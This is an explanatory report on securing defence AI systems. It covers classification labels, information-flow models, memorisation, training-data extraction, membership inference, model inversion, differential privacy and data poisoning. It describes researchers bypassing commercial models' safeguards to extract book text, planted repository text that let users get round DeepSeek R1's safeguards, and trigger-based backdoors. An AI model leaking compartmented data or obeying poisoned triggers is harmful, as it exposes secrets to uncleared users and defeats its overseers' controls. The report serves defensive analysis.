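# Securing Defence AI Systems from Training to the Sharing of Their Outputs

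## Security domains and the stages of a defence AI system

Defence and intelligence organisations classify information by the harm its disclosure would do, and keep each level on networks that only suitably vetted people can use. An AI system working on this information, usually a large language model with search and other tools, makes that separation harder to maintain because it combines material from many documents without reliably showing what came from each. The people securing the system therefore have to keep intruders out and also work out which legitimate users may see which answers.

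### Levels, compartments and release limits

A classification level reflects how much damage disclosure would cause. The United States has three levels, which President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification defines by the harm to national security: Confidential ("damage"), Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). Other countries and NATO use different scales. Britain dropped its Confidential level in 2014 and now uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. Australia has a level called Protected below Secret, and NATO has four levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret. Allies therefore agree on tables of equivalent levels before they exchange classified information.

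A clearance is the matching judgement about a person, made after vetting, that an agency can trust them with material up to a given level, such as Secret. To get access, they must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the particular information and whoever holds it agrees. Compartments turn need-to-know into a formal barrier. A compartment is a restricted category within a level, open only to people the agency has approved for that subject, such as one interception source or one satellite programme. A general with a Top Secret clearance but no approval for a compartment may not read its material.

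Release limits also restrict access by nationality. The American marking NOFORN bars all foreign readers, while REL TO precedes a list of countries that may receive the item. Britain and Australia have their own "eyes only" markings. The label on a piece of data consists of its classification level, compartments and release limits.

Agencies enforce all this mostly by keeping networks apart. A security domain is a network or set of systems under one security policy. The US military has an unclassified network, another for Secret material (SIPRNet) and another for Top Secret compartmented material (JWICS), and coalitions of allies run their own. Where two domains connect, the more highly classified one is called the high side and the other the low side. A spill occurs when classified data reaches a system or person not cleared for it, and somebody then has to trace and delete every copy.

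The Pentagon uses a parallel scale of Impact Levels for cloud computing. Level 5 (IL5) is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. IL6 covers information up to Secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and IL7 is for environments that handle Top Secret information (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026).

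Officials who want AI to be useful are pressing to lower these barriers. In October 2026 Andrew Mapes, deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, told an audience that "the expectation from the top is that you are going to share your data", whereas the need-to-know principle presumes that data will be withheld unless the recipient needs it. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), which reported the remark, also reported that the office's data efforts cover 800 sources and about 3 million users.

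### Two rules and a lattice

The standard formal account of these barriers is a mathematical model of a secure computer that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote for the US Air Force in 1973. The model compares labels, each made up of a level L and a set of compartments C. A label (L₁, C₁) *dominates* another label (L₂, C₂) when L₁ is at least as high as L₂ and C₁ contains every compartment in C₂. The model has two rules based on this comparison.

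- **No reading up.** A person or program may read an item only if the reader's label dominates the item's.
- **No writing down.** A person or program may write to an item only if the item's label dominates the writer's.

The ban on reading up restates the clearance system. The ban on writing down is less obvious, and it matters more for AI. When an analyst cleared for Top Secret opens a Top Secret file, any program running under her name can read the file too, and a faulty or malicious program could copy the contents somewhere public. Vetting the analyst does not make the program trustworthy. Bell and LaPadula therefore barred any program from writing below the level at which it is working. Writing up is still allowed, so a Secret user may send a question to a Top Secret system, but the system's reply would be a write down, which the rule forbids.

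Organisations sometimes have to move information to a lower security level, for example to warn soldiers. The security model allows this through "trusted subjects", which are people or programs exempt from the second rule because someone has established that they won't abuse the exemption. The classic example is a human release officer. Much of the difficulty with AI is deciding what should hold that exemption when a language model writes the text, since nobody can vet a language model as they would an officer, or prove its behaviour as they might for a small program.

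In some pairs of labels, neither dominates the other. Secret/X does not dominate Top Secret/Y because its level is too low, and Top Secret/Y does not dominate Secret/X because it lacks compartment X. Someone who holds only one of these labels may not read material at the other. What label should a report that draws on both carry?

Dorothy Denning supplied the general answer in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice, in the mathematical sense, is a set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, the lowest element that sits above both. For security labels, that means taking the higher level and the union of the compartments:

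**Secret/X combined with Top Secret/Y gives Top Secret/X,Y.**

A reader of the combined report needs a Top Secret clearance and approval for both compartments. Because a release list grants access rather than restricting it, the report may go only to countries on both sources' lists. If one source may go to Britain and Australia and the other only to Britain, the report may go only to Britain. Under Denning's rule, the result of any computation takes the least upper bound of its inputs' labels, and a program may store that result only where the same label or a higher one applies. Information-flow control, the practice of labelling data and blocking any movement the labels forbid, developed from this rule.

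The number of possible labels grows quickly. Four levels (counting unclassified) and ten compartments give 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096 combinations, even without release limits. No agency can build a separate network or model for each one.

Computer scientists have begun to apply the idea to AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as answer questions. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every user, agent, outside environment and item of data a numerical level, and denies access when an item is more sensitive than the reader's level permits, which is the ban on reading up. It uses a single number to avoid the overhead of a full lattice. That simplification is reasonable for a web-browsing assistant but poorly suited to intelligence work. Single numbers can always be ranked, so they cannot represent labels such as Secret/X and Top Secret/Y, neither of which outranks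 the other. The same number also has to represent both sensitivity and trustworthiness, even though an intercepted enemy message may be Top Secret and deliberately false.

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrecy but not integrity (whether information is sound), so they do not guard against false information. In 1977, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity. In his version, a trusted process should not read less trustworthy data, and an untrusted process should not write to more trustworthy data. An intelligence assistant would routinely break the first rule because its job requires it to read doubtful material.

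Another weakness of the lattice is that it gives only the minimum label for an output. Aggregation, the combining of individually harmless items into something more sensitive, can push the proper label above that of any source. Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom, gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer amounts to a list of military weaknesses that none of the documents contained. Lee has products to sell, but aggregation is a real problem and much older than AI. AI reduces the labour involved. An analyst might have needed a week to assemble that list, and might have noticed while doing so that it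 was becoming sensitive.

### Where a language model holds information

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During *training*, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve the predictions. The weights determine the model's behaviour, and they are all that remains of the training text once training ends. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

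*Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller and more specialised collection of data. An agency would typically take a commercial model that already handles language well and fine-tune it on the agency's past reports, so that the model learns the house style and subject matter. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as the original training did.

The *context* is the text the model receives for one task: standing instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the results of any tools. In ordinary use, the context does not change the weights. The model retains nothing after the task ends, although the surrounding software may well keep a log.

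*Retrieval* is the usual way of giving a model facts without training it on them. When a user asks a question, a search system finds passages that seem relevant in a document store and adds them to the model's context. Each document remains a separate file with its own label, so the system can check the user's clearance before fetching anything, and an administrator can remove a document's contents just by deleting the file.

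Each training document changes the weights slightly, and these changes combine, so no region of the weights corresponds to compartment X. Taken literally, Denning's rule means that a model fine-tuned on Secret/X and Top Secret/Y documents has Top Secret/X,Y weights, and that all its answers carry the same label, even an answer about the weather. Whether this is sensible depends on how much of the training text someone could extract from the model, which has to be determined by experiment. The rule is equally strict about context, so one Top Secret paragraph among forty pages of press cuttings makes the whole answer Top Secret.

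### An invented example

Suppose that agency A, an intelligence service, owns an analysis assistant. To build it, A fine-tuned a commercial model on its own reports, which are Top Secret and belong to compartment X, and connected the model to a document store holding material at that label and below. Agency B, a military headquarters in the same country, works on a Secret network. Its analysts have Secret clearances and no approval for X, but they are allowed to query A's assistant. Some of the resulting reports also go to ally C, a foreign defence ministry, over a coalition network.

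An analyst at B asks whether a coastal missile battery has moved. The search system finds a Secret satellite report, releasable to C, showing an empty site on Wednesday. It also finds a local newspaper story about road closures and an intercepted telephone call, labelled Top Secret/X and barred to foreigners, in which an officer mentions leaving on Tuesday night. The assistant replies that the battery has probably left.

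The question went from the low side to the high side, which Bell and LaPadula permit. The reply has to go back down, but under the lattice rule it is Top Secret/X with no foreign release, so neither B nor C may have it, even though the satellite report alone would support the same sentence. The intercept may have made no difference, or it may have changed "may have left" to "has probably left", and nobody can tell which from reading the reply. A could restrict the search to Secret documents whenever B asks, but the weights of the model producing the reply would still be Top Secret/X. A could also have an officer check every reply, which is slow, or pass replies through a cross-domain solution, an approved system that controls transfers between domains, but that system would need some basis for deciding which replies to release. If the reply had given Tuesday night as the time, it would have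 revealed to B something that only the intercept contained, and an alert reader at C might have guessed that A was listening to that officer's telephone.

### What is exposed at each stage

The assistant's lifecycle consists of training, deployment, post-deployment analysis and the sharing of outputs. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, instead uses design, development, deployment and operation. Those stages suit a company guarding one product, but they group everything after release under operation. Sharing needs its own row because, in the invented case, A's control weakens sharply once a report reaches B, and further once it reaches C.

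| Stage | Assets present | Who can reach them | Possible loss of secrecy | Possible loss of integrity | Possible loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A's reports and their labels; the commercial base model; training code; the new weights | A's engineers and data staff; contractors; the model's supplier, through what it ships | Someone copies the reports, or later recovers passages from the weights | An attacker plants false documents, or the base model arrives already tampered with | A spill into the training data forces A to discard the weights and start again |
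| Deployment | Weights; standing instructions; document store; questions and contexts; connected tools | Analysts at A; analysts at B, through the question box; administrators; the cloud host | X material reaches B in a reply; a thief takes the weights; B's questions reveal what B is planning | Text hidden in a retrieved document steers the reply | An outage, or a supplier or minister withdraws the model |
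| Post-deployment analysis | Logs of questions, contexts and replies; user ratings; test results; retrained weights | Auditors; testers; engineers; perhaps the supplier's support staff | Logs pile up material from every compartment the assistant has touched | Someone edits the logs to hide misuse, or bad ratings feed into retraining | Missing logs leave a spill untraceable |
| Sharing of outputs | Reports, their labels and their source references | Readers at B and C, and anyone to whom they pass a copy | A wrong label sends C what it may not have; a series of reports exposes a source | B or C takes a model's mistake for A's considered finding | Cautious marking or slow review holds back a warning until it is useless |

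The losses in the table have two kinds of cause, accidents and attacks, which call for different evidence. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accidents, whose frequency engineers can reasonably estimate from past data, from attacks, for which past frequency is a poor guide. An adversary who has found the trigger for a failure may be able to cause it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million tries. If a test shows that the assistant leaks X material in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, A has learned something about the risk from careless users at B but very little about the risk from a spy there.

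Most protections recur from stage to stage. Of the 15 families of security controls in RAND's guide, 11 appear in all four of its phases, including access control, checks on where data came from, and logging. Monitoring of the running system begins only at deployment. RAND wrote the guide for AI systems in general, so its families contain nothing specific to compartments or release lists.

### American military use by late 2026

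The US Defense Department runs commercial models on unclassified and classified networks under separate arrangements. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in March 2026 in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the work starts with unclassified networks, because most users are there, and then moves to classified and Top Secret ones.

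The unclassified side is already very large. GenAI.mil, a portal for the whole department, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok on 31 August 2026, and that all three have cleared IL5. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and that the military ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models.

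The portal still had limited access to other systems. One official complained in September that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents. Yet the department counts more than 100,000 custom agents on the platform. The two accounts probably differ because "agent" can mean anything from a saved set of instructions to a program that acts by itself. The difference matters greatly for security because a chat window exposes only what its user pastes in.

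The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on classified networks at IL6 and IL7. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office dates the announcement to 1 May. Signing an agreement does not mean a system is running, and DefenseScoop could not establish at the time whether all eight companies were authorised to operate on those networks. The announcement does not explain how anyone would keep one compartment's material from another's users. Plans to train models on classified data would go further than deployment.

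Better evidence of actual use came in September, while the department was replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their military use. A federal appeals court upheld the department's ban on the company later that month (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and he compared soldiers' experiences with ChatGPT and Grok on the Maven Smart System (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Palantir builds that system for command and for fusing intelligence from many sources, so by then at least two companies' models were working on a system designed to combine material. Michael praised the models, but as the official in charge he is not an independent judge of them.

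Press coverage is unclear on whether GenAI.mil itself had reached the classified networks. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported in July that the platform already hosted several companies' products at IL6 and IL7. But the same article quotes Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, as only "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil, and the August additions were at IL5. The July report probably confused the portal with the separate agreements made in May.

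Less information about all this is now public. A September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office. American classification markings already use "SI" for a communications-intelligence compartment. The office's redesigned website names two officials, fewer than before. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven programme.

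## Training: what a model retains from classified data

By early 2026, commercial language models were already processing classified documents for the US military, but only in their context, one task at a time. In March, *MIT Technology Review*, citing an unnamed defence official, reported a plan for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would then alter the models' weights.

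The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, using a copy of a company's model. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department planned to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* names OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, as the likely companies because both had recently signed agreements with the department.

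Engadget also cites Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI and does not expect the secrets to reach the public, since the new models would stay inside the military. The danger is leaks between departments. If the whole military uses one model, people may get information from it that their clearance does not cover. An accredited data centre does not prevent this, because the people asking are legitimate users. In the invented example, analysts at agency B could learn what was in compartment X from agency A's assistant, which would be damaging even if nothing reached the press.

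No public report since March has confirmed that classified training has begun. In July, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos would run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for classified work. Such a cloud could be used to train models or just to run them.

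Contracts from 2025 also suggest that the Pentagon may have wanted AI companies to retrain their models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon could give Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI test datasets and briefings on missions and threats, and it hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas including intelligence analysis. Refinement could mean retraining or just better instructions. The government blacked out the descriptions of what it later added to the contracts.

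OpenAI's promise not to train its models on data from GenAI.mil is also limited. According to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), it covers the company's public and commercial models, which would still allow OpenAI to train a military-only model on the data.

### How much the weights can hold

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It learns by predicting the next token, and it mostly learns how language works and what the world is like. But when a passage recurs often, or resembles nothing else in the training data, the model can also improve its predictions by storing the passage itself in its weights. Memorisation means retaining specific training data in a form that someone can recover.

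*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation through compression. A model that gives a text the probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so more probable texts take fewer bits. The paper compares each trained model with a reference model that has broad knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the trained model, the trained model holds 180 bits of information about that particular sentence.

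One study measured the most a model can memorise by training small models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. The amount memorised grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had earlier found 2 bits per parameter for facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a working range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

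On these figures, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If agency A has 100,000 reports of 1,000 words each, the whole archive contains around 600 million bits, since English text compresses to roughly one bit per character. That is about 2% of the model's capacity, so lack of room will not stop the model from memorising all of it. This rough calculation is generous because Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas A would start from a commercial model whose weights already store other information. How much space fine-tuning can free up is an open question.

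Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full, and begin to generalise once the data exceeds it. Commercial models train on far more text than they could store, which is why the average web page leaves little trace in them. An agency's archive is tiny by comparison, so the agency cannot assume that a model fine-tuned on it will retain as little of each document.

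A model can also retain secrets by generalising. Suppose that 400 of A's reports together show that a certain ministry changes its telephones on the first of each month. A model that learns this pattern has learned a secret, even though it may be unable to recite any single report.

Two common practices in intelligence work make memorisation more likely. The first is that intelligence reports constantly quote one another, so the same passage can appear many times in the training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found memorisation increases with the number of times a text appears in training, as well as with the size of the model. The second is that agencies often work in languages with less training text. The paper also cites evidence that, among related languages, models memorise more from these.

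### Extracting passages

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of the whole continuation is the product of 50 token probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a 99% chance, it will complete the passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure drops to about 0.5%, but someone who asks 1,000 times still has better than a 99% chance of seeing the passage at least once. An agency that tests each passage only once will therefore underestimate what an insider could get by asking repeatedly.

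Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could recover hundreds of verbatim passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, despite the training meant to prevent it.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports how much text from books could be extracted from four commercial models. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only long stretches that matched the book almost word for word. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. For the other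 two models, the researchers first had to bypass safeguards, which took 258 automated attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

Those percentages are a poor guide to how much of a classified archive a model would reproduce. The researchers mostly picked books that another model had memorised heavily, and even so most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. The internet also contains many copies of Harry Potter, while an intercepted telephone call might appear in only one report. The failure of the safeguards, however, is relevant to classified data. All four companies had reason to stop their models from reciting copyrighted novels, and had trained or filtered them to prevent it. Training a model not to repeat its source material should not be the only safeguard that keeps B's analysts from seeing material in compartment X.

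Good guessing can also be mistaken for memory. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia articles. Asked for only 10 further tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the passages from its training data. It also completed about 1.8% of comparable passages written after its training ended, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable prose. Military reports are full of stock phrases, so a careless test at A would probably produce many false alarms.

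Their remedy is to compare each suspect passage with controls, which are similar passages that were not in the model's training data. If *k* of the *N* controls score at least as high as the suspect passage, the suspect passage has a *p*-value of (1 + *k*)/(*N* + 1). A passage that scores higher than all of 999 controls has a *p*-value of 0.001, meaning that a passage of the same kind that was not in the training data would score that high only one time in a thousand. Good controls are hard for outsiders to find, but Agency A could get them by picking some reports at random and keeping them out of the training.

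Cooper and colleagues then applied the idea to books and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For one book, a 50-token continuation counted as memorised even if the model would produce it only once in 10²⁷ attempts, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. Nobody at B will ever see such a passage by asking the model questions. But stolen weights can reveal more than the model's answers do. A thief who has also obtained the passage elsewhere could calculate its probability directly and confirm that A had trained on it.

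A passage that the test does not extract may still be in the weights, since another prompt might produce it. All these tests also look for wording, but the classified part of a report is usually a fact. If the assistant tells B that the missile battery left on Tuesday night, it has leaked the intercept, whatever words it uses.

### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the attacker has a copy of the record and measures how well the model predicts it. If the prediction score is above a chosen cut-off, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

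In a stronger method, LiRA, the attacker trains many models of the same kind, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model more closely resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested this on models of up to 1 billion parameters, using a large collection of web text. The attack had limited success. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, stayed below 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

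The ratio of data to model size seems to explain much of the weakness. Morris and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different-sized collections of 64-token snippets and ran the simple version of the test. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of the training snippets the test finds with how often the snippets it flags are correct. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Snippets in the training data | F1 score of the membership test |
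|---|---|
| 19 million | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 0.55 |

A's 100,000 reports would make about 2 million snippets, well below the smallest collection in the table. This suggests that an attacker could tell quite reliably which documents A had used for training, at least if A trained a model of this size on nothing else. The risk may be lower if A fine-tunes an existing model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA lost much of its advantage when developers guarded against overfitting (learning the examples too closely) or built on an already trained model. Extraction tests alone can miss the risk of membership inference. In some of Morris and colleagues' runs, the membership score reached 0.97 although they could not extract a single passage.

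A test's accuracy does not by itself tell an attacker how far to trust a positive result. That also depends on the *prior*, the probability of membership before running the test. Suppose that an attacker has 10,000 documents, of which 1% were in the training data, and a test that flags 20% of the members and 1% of the rest. It will flag 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 others. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged document really was in the training data:

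**(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.002 / 0.0119 ≈ 17%**

Five out of six flagged documents are false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* also found in experiments that, for models that generalise well, the share of correct positives fell from near-perfect to much lower levels under realistic priors.

This is limited comfort for an intelligence agency, because its most dangerous adversaries start with a prior above 1%. A foreign ministry that suspects A of reading its telegrams has the exact text of every one. If it already puts the chance at 30%, a positive result from the same test raises that to about 90%. It can also test a thousand telegrams together. The test should flag about 10 if A never had them, and about 200 if A trained on them all. As long as the test's errors are largely independent, the ministry would be in little doubt and would change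 its codes, without having recovered a word of A's reporting. It would, however, need the probabilities that the model gives to each text, which it could get from a stolen copy of the weights but not from an ordinary chat window.

### Reconstructing training images

Model inversion approximately reconstructs a model's training data from the trained model. For example, to attack a program that recognises vehicles in photographs, an attacker starts with an arbitrary image, checks how strongly the program scores it as a tank, changes it slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times. A second model, trained to generate realistic pictures, keeps the image from turning into noise. The final image shows what the program has learned about tanks, and may resemble its training photographs. This matters for equipment that an enemy can capture, such as a drone with a recognition model on board.

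*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter et al., 2025) presents a system for testing models against model inversion attacks, built with funding from the US Military Academy. The system reconstructs a set of images for each class the target model recognises, and uses another AI model to write a caption for each one. It then averages four measures of loss into a single score. A score below 55% counts as low risk, and one above 65% as high.

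The first tests used everyday images in ten classes. The target model's design clearly affected the risk score. In one comparison, VGG16, an older image-recognition design, scored 69%, which is high risk, while the newer ResNet50 scored 56%, near the bottom of the medium band.

The military trial used a public dataset of vehicle photographs in five classes: air defence, self-propelled artillery, tanks, and the Soviet-designed BMP and BTR armoured vehicles. The researchers ran the attack first with off-the-shelf tools and then with tools they had trained on these photographs.

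| Measure | What it counts | Off-the-shelf tools | Tools trained on the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | How often an independent classifier puts a reconstruction in the right class | 100% | 97% |
| Feature loss | How often the caption points to the right class | 15% | 28% |
| Label loss | How often an image-labelling model picks the right class from a list | 26% | 33% |
| Model stealing loss | How well a copycat model, trained on the reconstructions, classifies the original training images | 23% | 26% |
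| Average | | 41% | 46% |

Both averages fall in the low-risk band, but the near-perfect quality loss inflates them. That score is largely an artefact, because the system keeps only reconstructions that the target model classifies correctly. Without it, the averages drop to 21% and 29%. Random guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time, so with off-the-shelf tools the attack recovered almost nothing. The target model classified only about 70% of new vehicle photographs correctly, and a better model might leak more. The improvement in the second column came from giving the attack tools the target's own training images, a worst case that few real attackers could match.

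The system is mainly useful for comparing designs, such as VGG16 and ResNet50, before deployment. It does not apply to language models. Its measures also concern classes of object rather than specific scenes, and an enemy learns less from a reconstruction of a typical tank than from one that shows a particular tank in a particular valley.

### Differential privacy

Testing can find leaks, but cannot prove that there are none. *Differential privacy* offers a mathematical limit instead. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

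**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by no more than e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. To achieve this, engineers work out how each record would change the weights, cap the size of that change, and add random noise to the total before applying it.

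The guarantee limits every possible membership test, including those not yet invented. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of the members. In the worked example, the chance that a flagged document is genuine would fall from 17% to less than 3%.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much less useful differential privacy makes a model. It has a billion parameters, and Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation in it, but judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored about 11%, against about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. An agency could expect a smaller loss from fine-tuning an existing model, because the model would already have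 learned language and only the training on the agency's data would need noise. The model would still lose recall of details that appear in only one or two reports, and intelligence analysts are often looking for those details.

The more serious limitation for an agency is that the guarantee applies to individual records. If 20 of A's reports mention the same informant, removing one barely affects what the model learns, since the other 19 remain. For a group of *k* records the factor becomes e^(kε), so with ε = 1 and 20 reports it is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. Google similarly warned that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide a fact that many of its training sequences contain.

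A record could be defined as everything that derives from one informant. Somebody would have to find every mention, including the indirect ones in other people's assessments. All of the informant's reporting together would have no more influence than a single record, so the model would learn very little from it. Removing exact duplicates from the training data is easier and reduces verbatim memorisation, but it would not remove 20 differently worded reports of the same fact.

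### What label the weights should carry

The experiments give good reasons to apply Denning's rule to the weights file and give it the combined label of all its training data. Anyone who has a copy can query the model without limit, calculate exact probabilities, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The available tests can confirm that a passage is present but cannot rule it out. A also cannot get a copy back once it has left its control.

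No American, British, Australian or NATO rule on how to mark weights appears to be public. The nearest American authority is the 2009 executive order on classification. Its definition of derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and the new material carries its sources' markings. Weights that can be made to reproduce a Secret report clearly fit that definition. Whether it also covers weights from which nobody has recovered any classified information is open to interpretation. *AI Data Security*, a guide that American, British, Australian and New Zealand cyber-security agencies issued in May 2025, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. The guide is advisory and this recommendation covers only outputs, but an agency that followed it would find it hard to justify giving the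 weights a lower classification than the model's outputs.

The main drawback is that the model becomes harder to share. One NOFORN report in the training data would bar every ally from using it. Compartments also shrink the pool of users quickly. Suppose an agency has 3,000 analysts, its training data covers five compartments, and a fifth of the analysts are approved for each. If the approvals were independent, only about one analyst could use the model. Real approvals overlap, so the true number would be higher, but each new compartment still reduces the number of people who can use the model, even as it broadens what the model covers. That pushes agencies towards separate models or add-on weights for each clearance, or towards keeping compartmented material out of training and relying on retrieval.

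Applying the rule to every answer would classify even a remark about the weather. That is a strong objection to labelling answers this way, but a much weaker one to labelling the file of weights. Keeping the weights in a Top Secret data centre costs an agency little if it already has one. Releasing answers at a lower label is a separate decision, which depends on what they reveal. An official with authority over the source material could also downgrade the weights after testing. At present that official would have little evidence to rely on, because the published experiments on language models use novels, web pages, Wikipedia and random strings, and no public experiment has fine-tuned a model on intelligence reports.

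The label also makes it more expensive to change supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September 2026 that depending on a single company's model had been a mistake, because the leader in the field changes every month, Vincent reports. Fine-tuning applies to only one set of weights, so if the department trains a model on classified data and then moves to a better one, it will have to repeat the training and will have a second set of highly classified weights to guard or destroy.

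## Training: poisoned data, tampered models and suppliers

Agency A's classified fine-tuning is a small addition to a commercial model. An outside supplier trained that model on text A has never seen, and the model runs on software A did not write. An attacker may have tampered with the data, the model or the software long before any of it reached A's network.

*Poisoning* means planting data in a model's training set to make the model behave as an attacker wants. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or, in a photograph, a painted marking. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

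### How a flaw gets in

Developers collect trillions of words from the public web, where anyone can write. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have altered 0.01% of either of two large image collections for about $60. The collections listed the pictures' web addresses rather than storing copies, and some of the addresses had lapsed and were for sale. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get round the model's safeguards. An attacker who plants text this way can't be sure it will reach the model, because the developer may filter it out or never collect it.

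Developers also buy datasets and pay contractors to write example answers and rate the model's answers. Planting bad examples in this data usually takes an insider, but an insider at the developer can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies check this data less carefully than web pages. Even A's own archive is not entirely safe, because its reports quote intercepted messages and foreign newspapers, and an adversary who suspects that A is collecting these can choose their wording.

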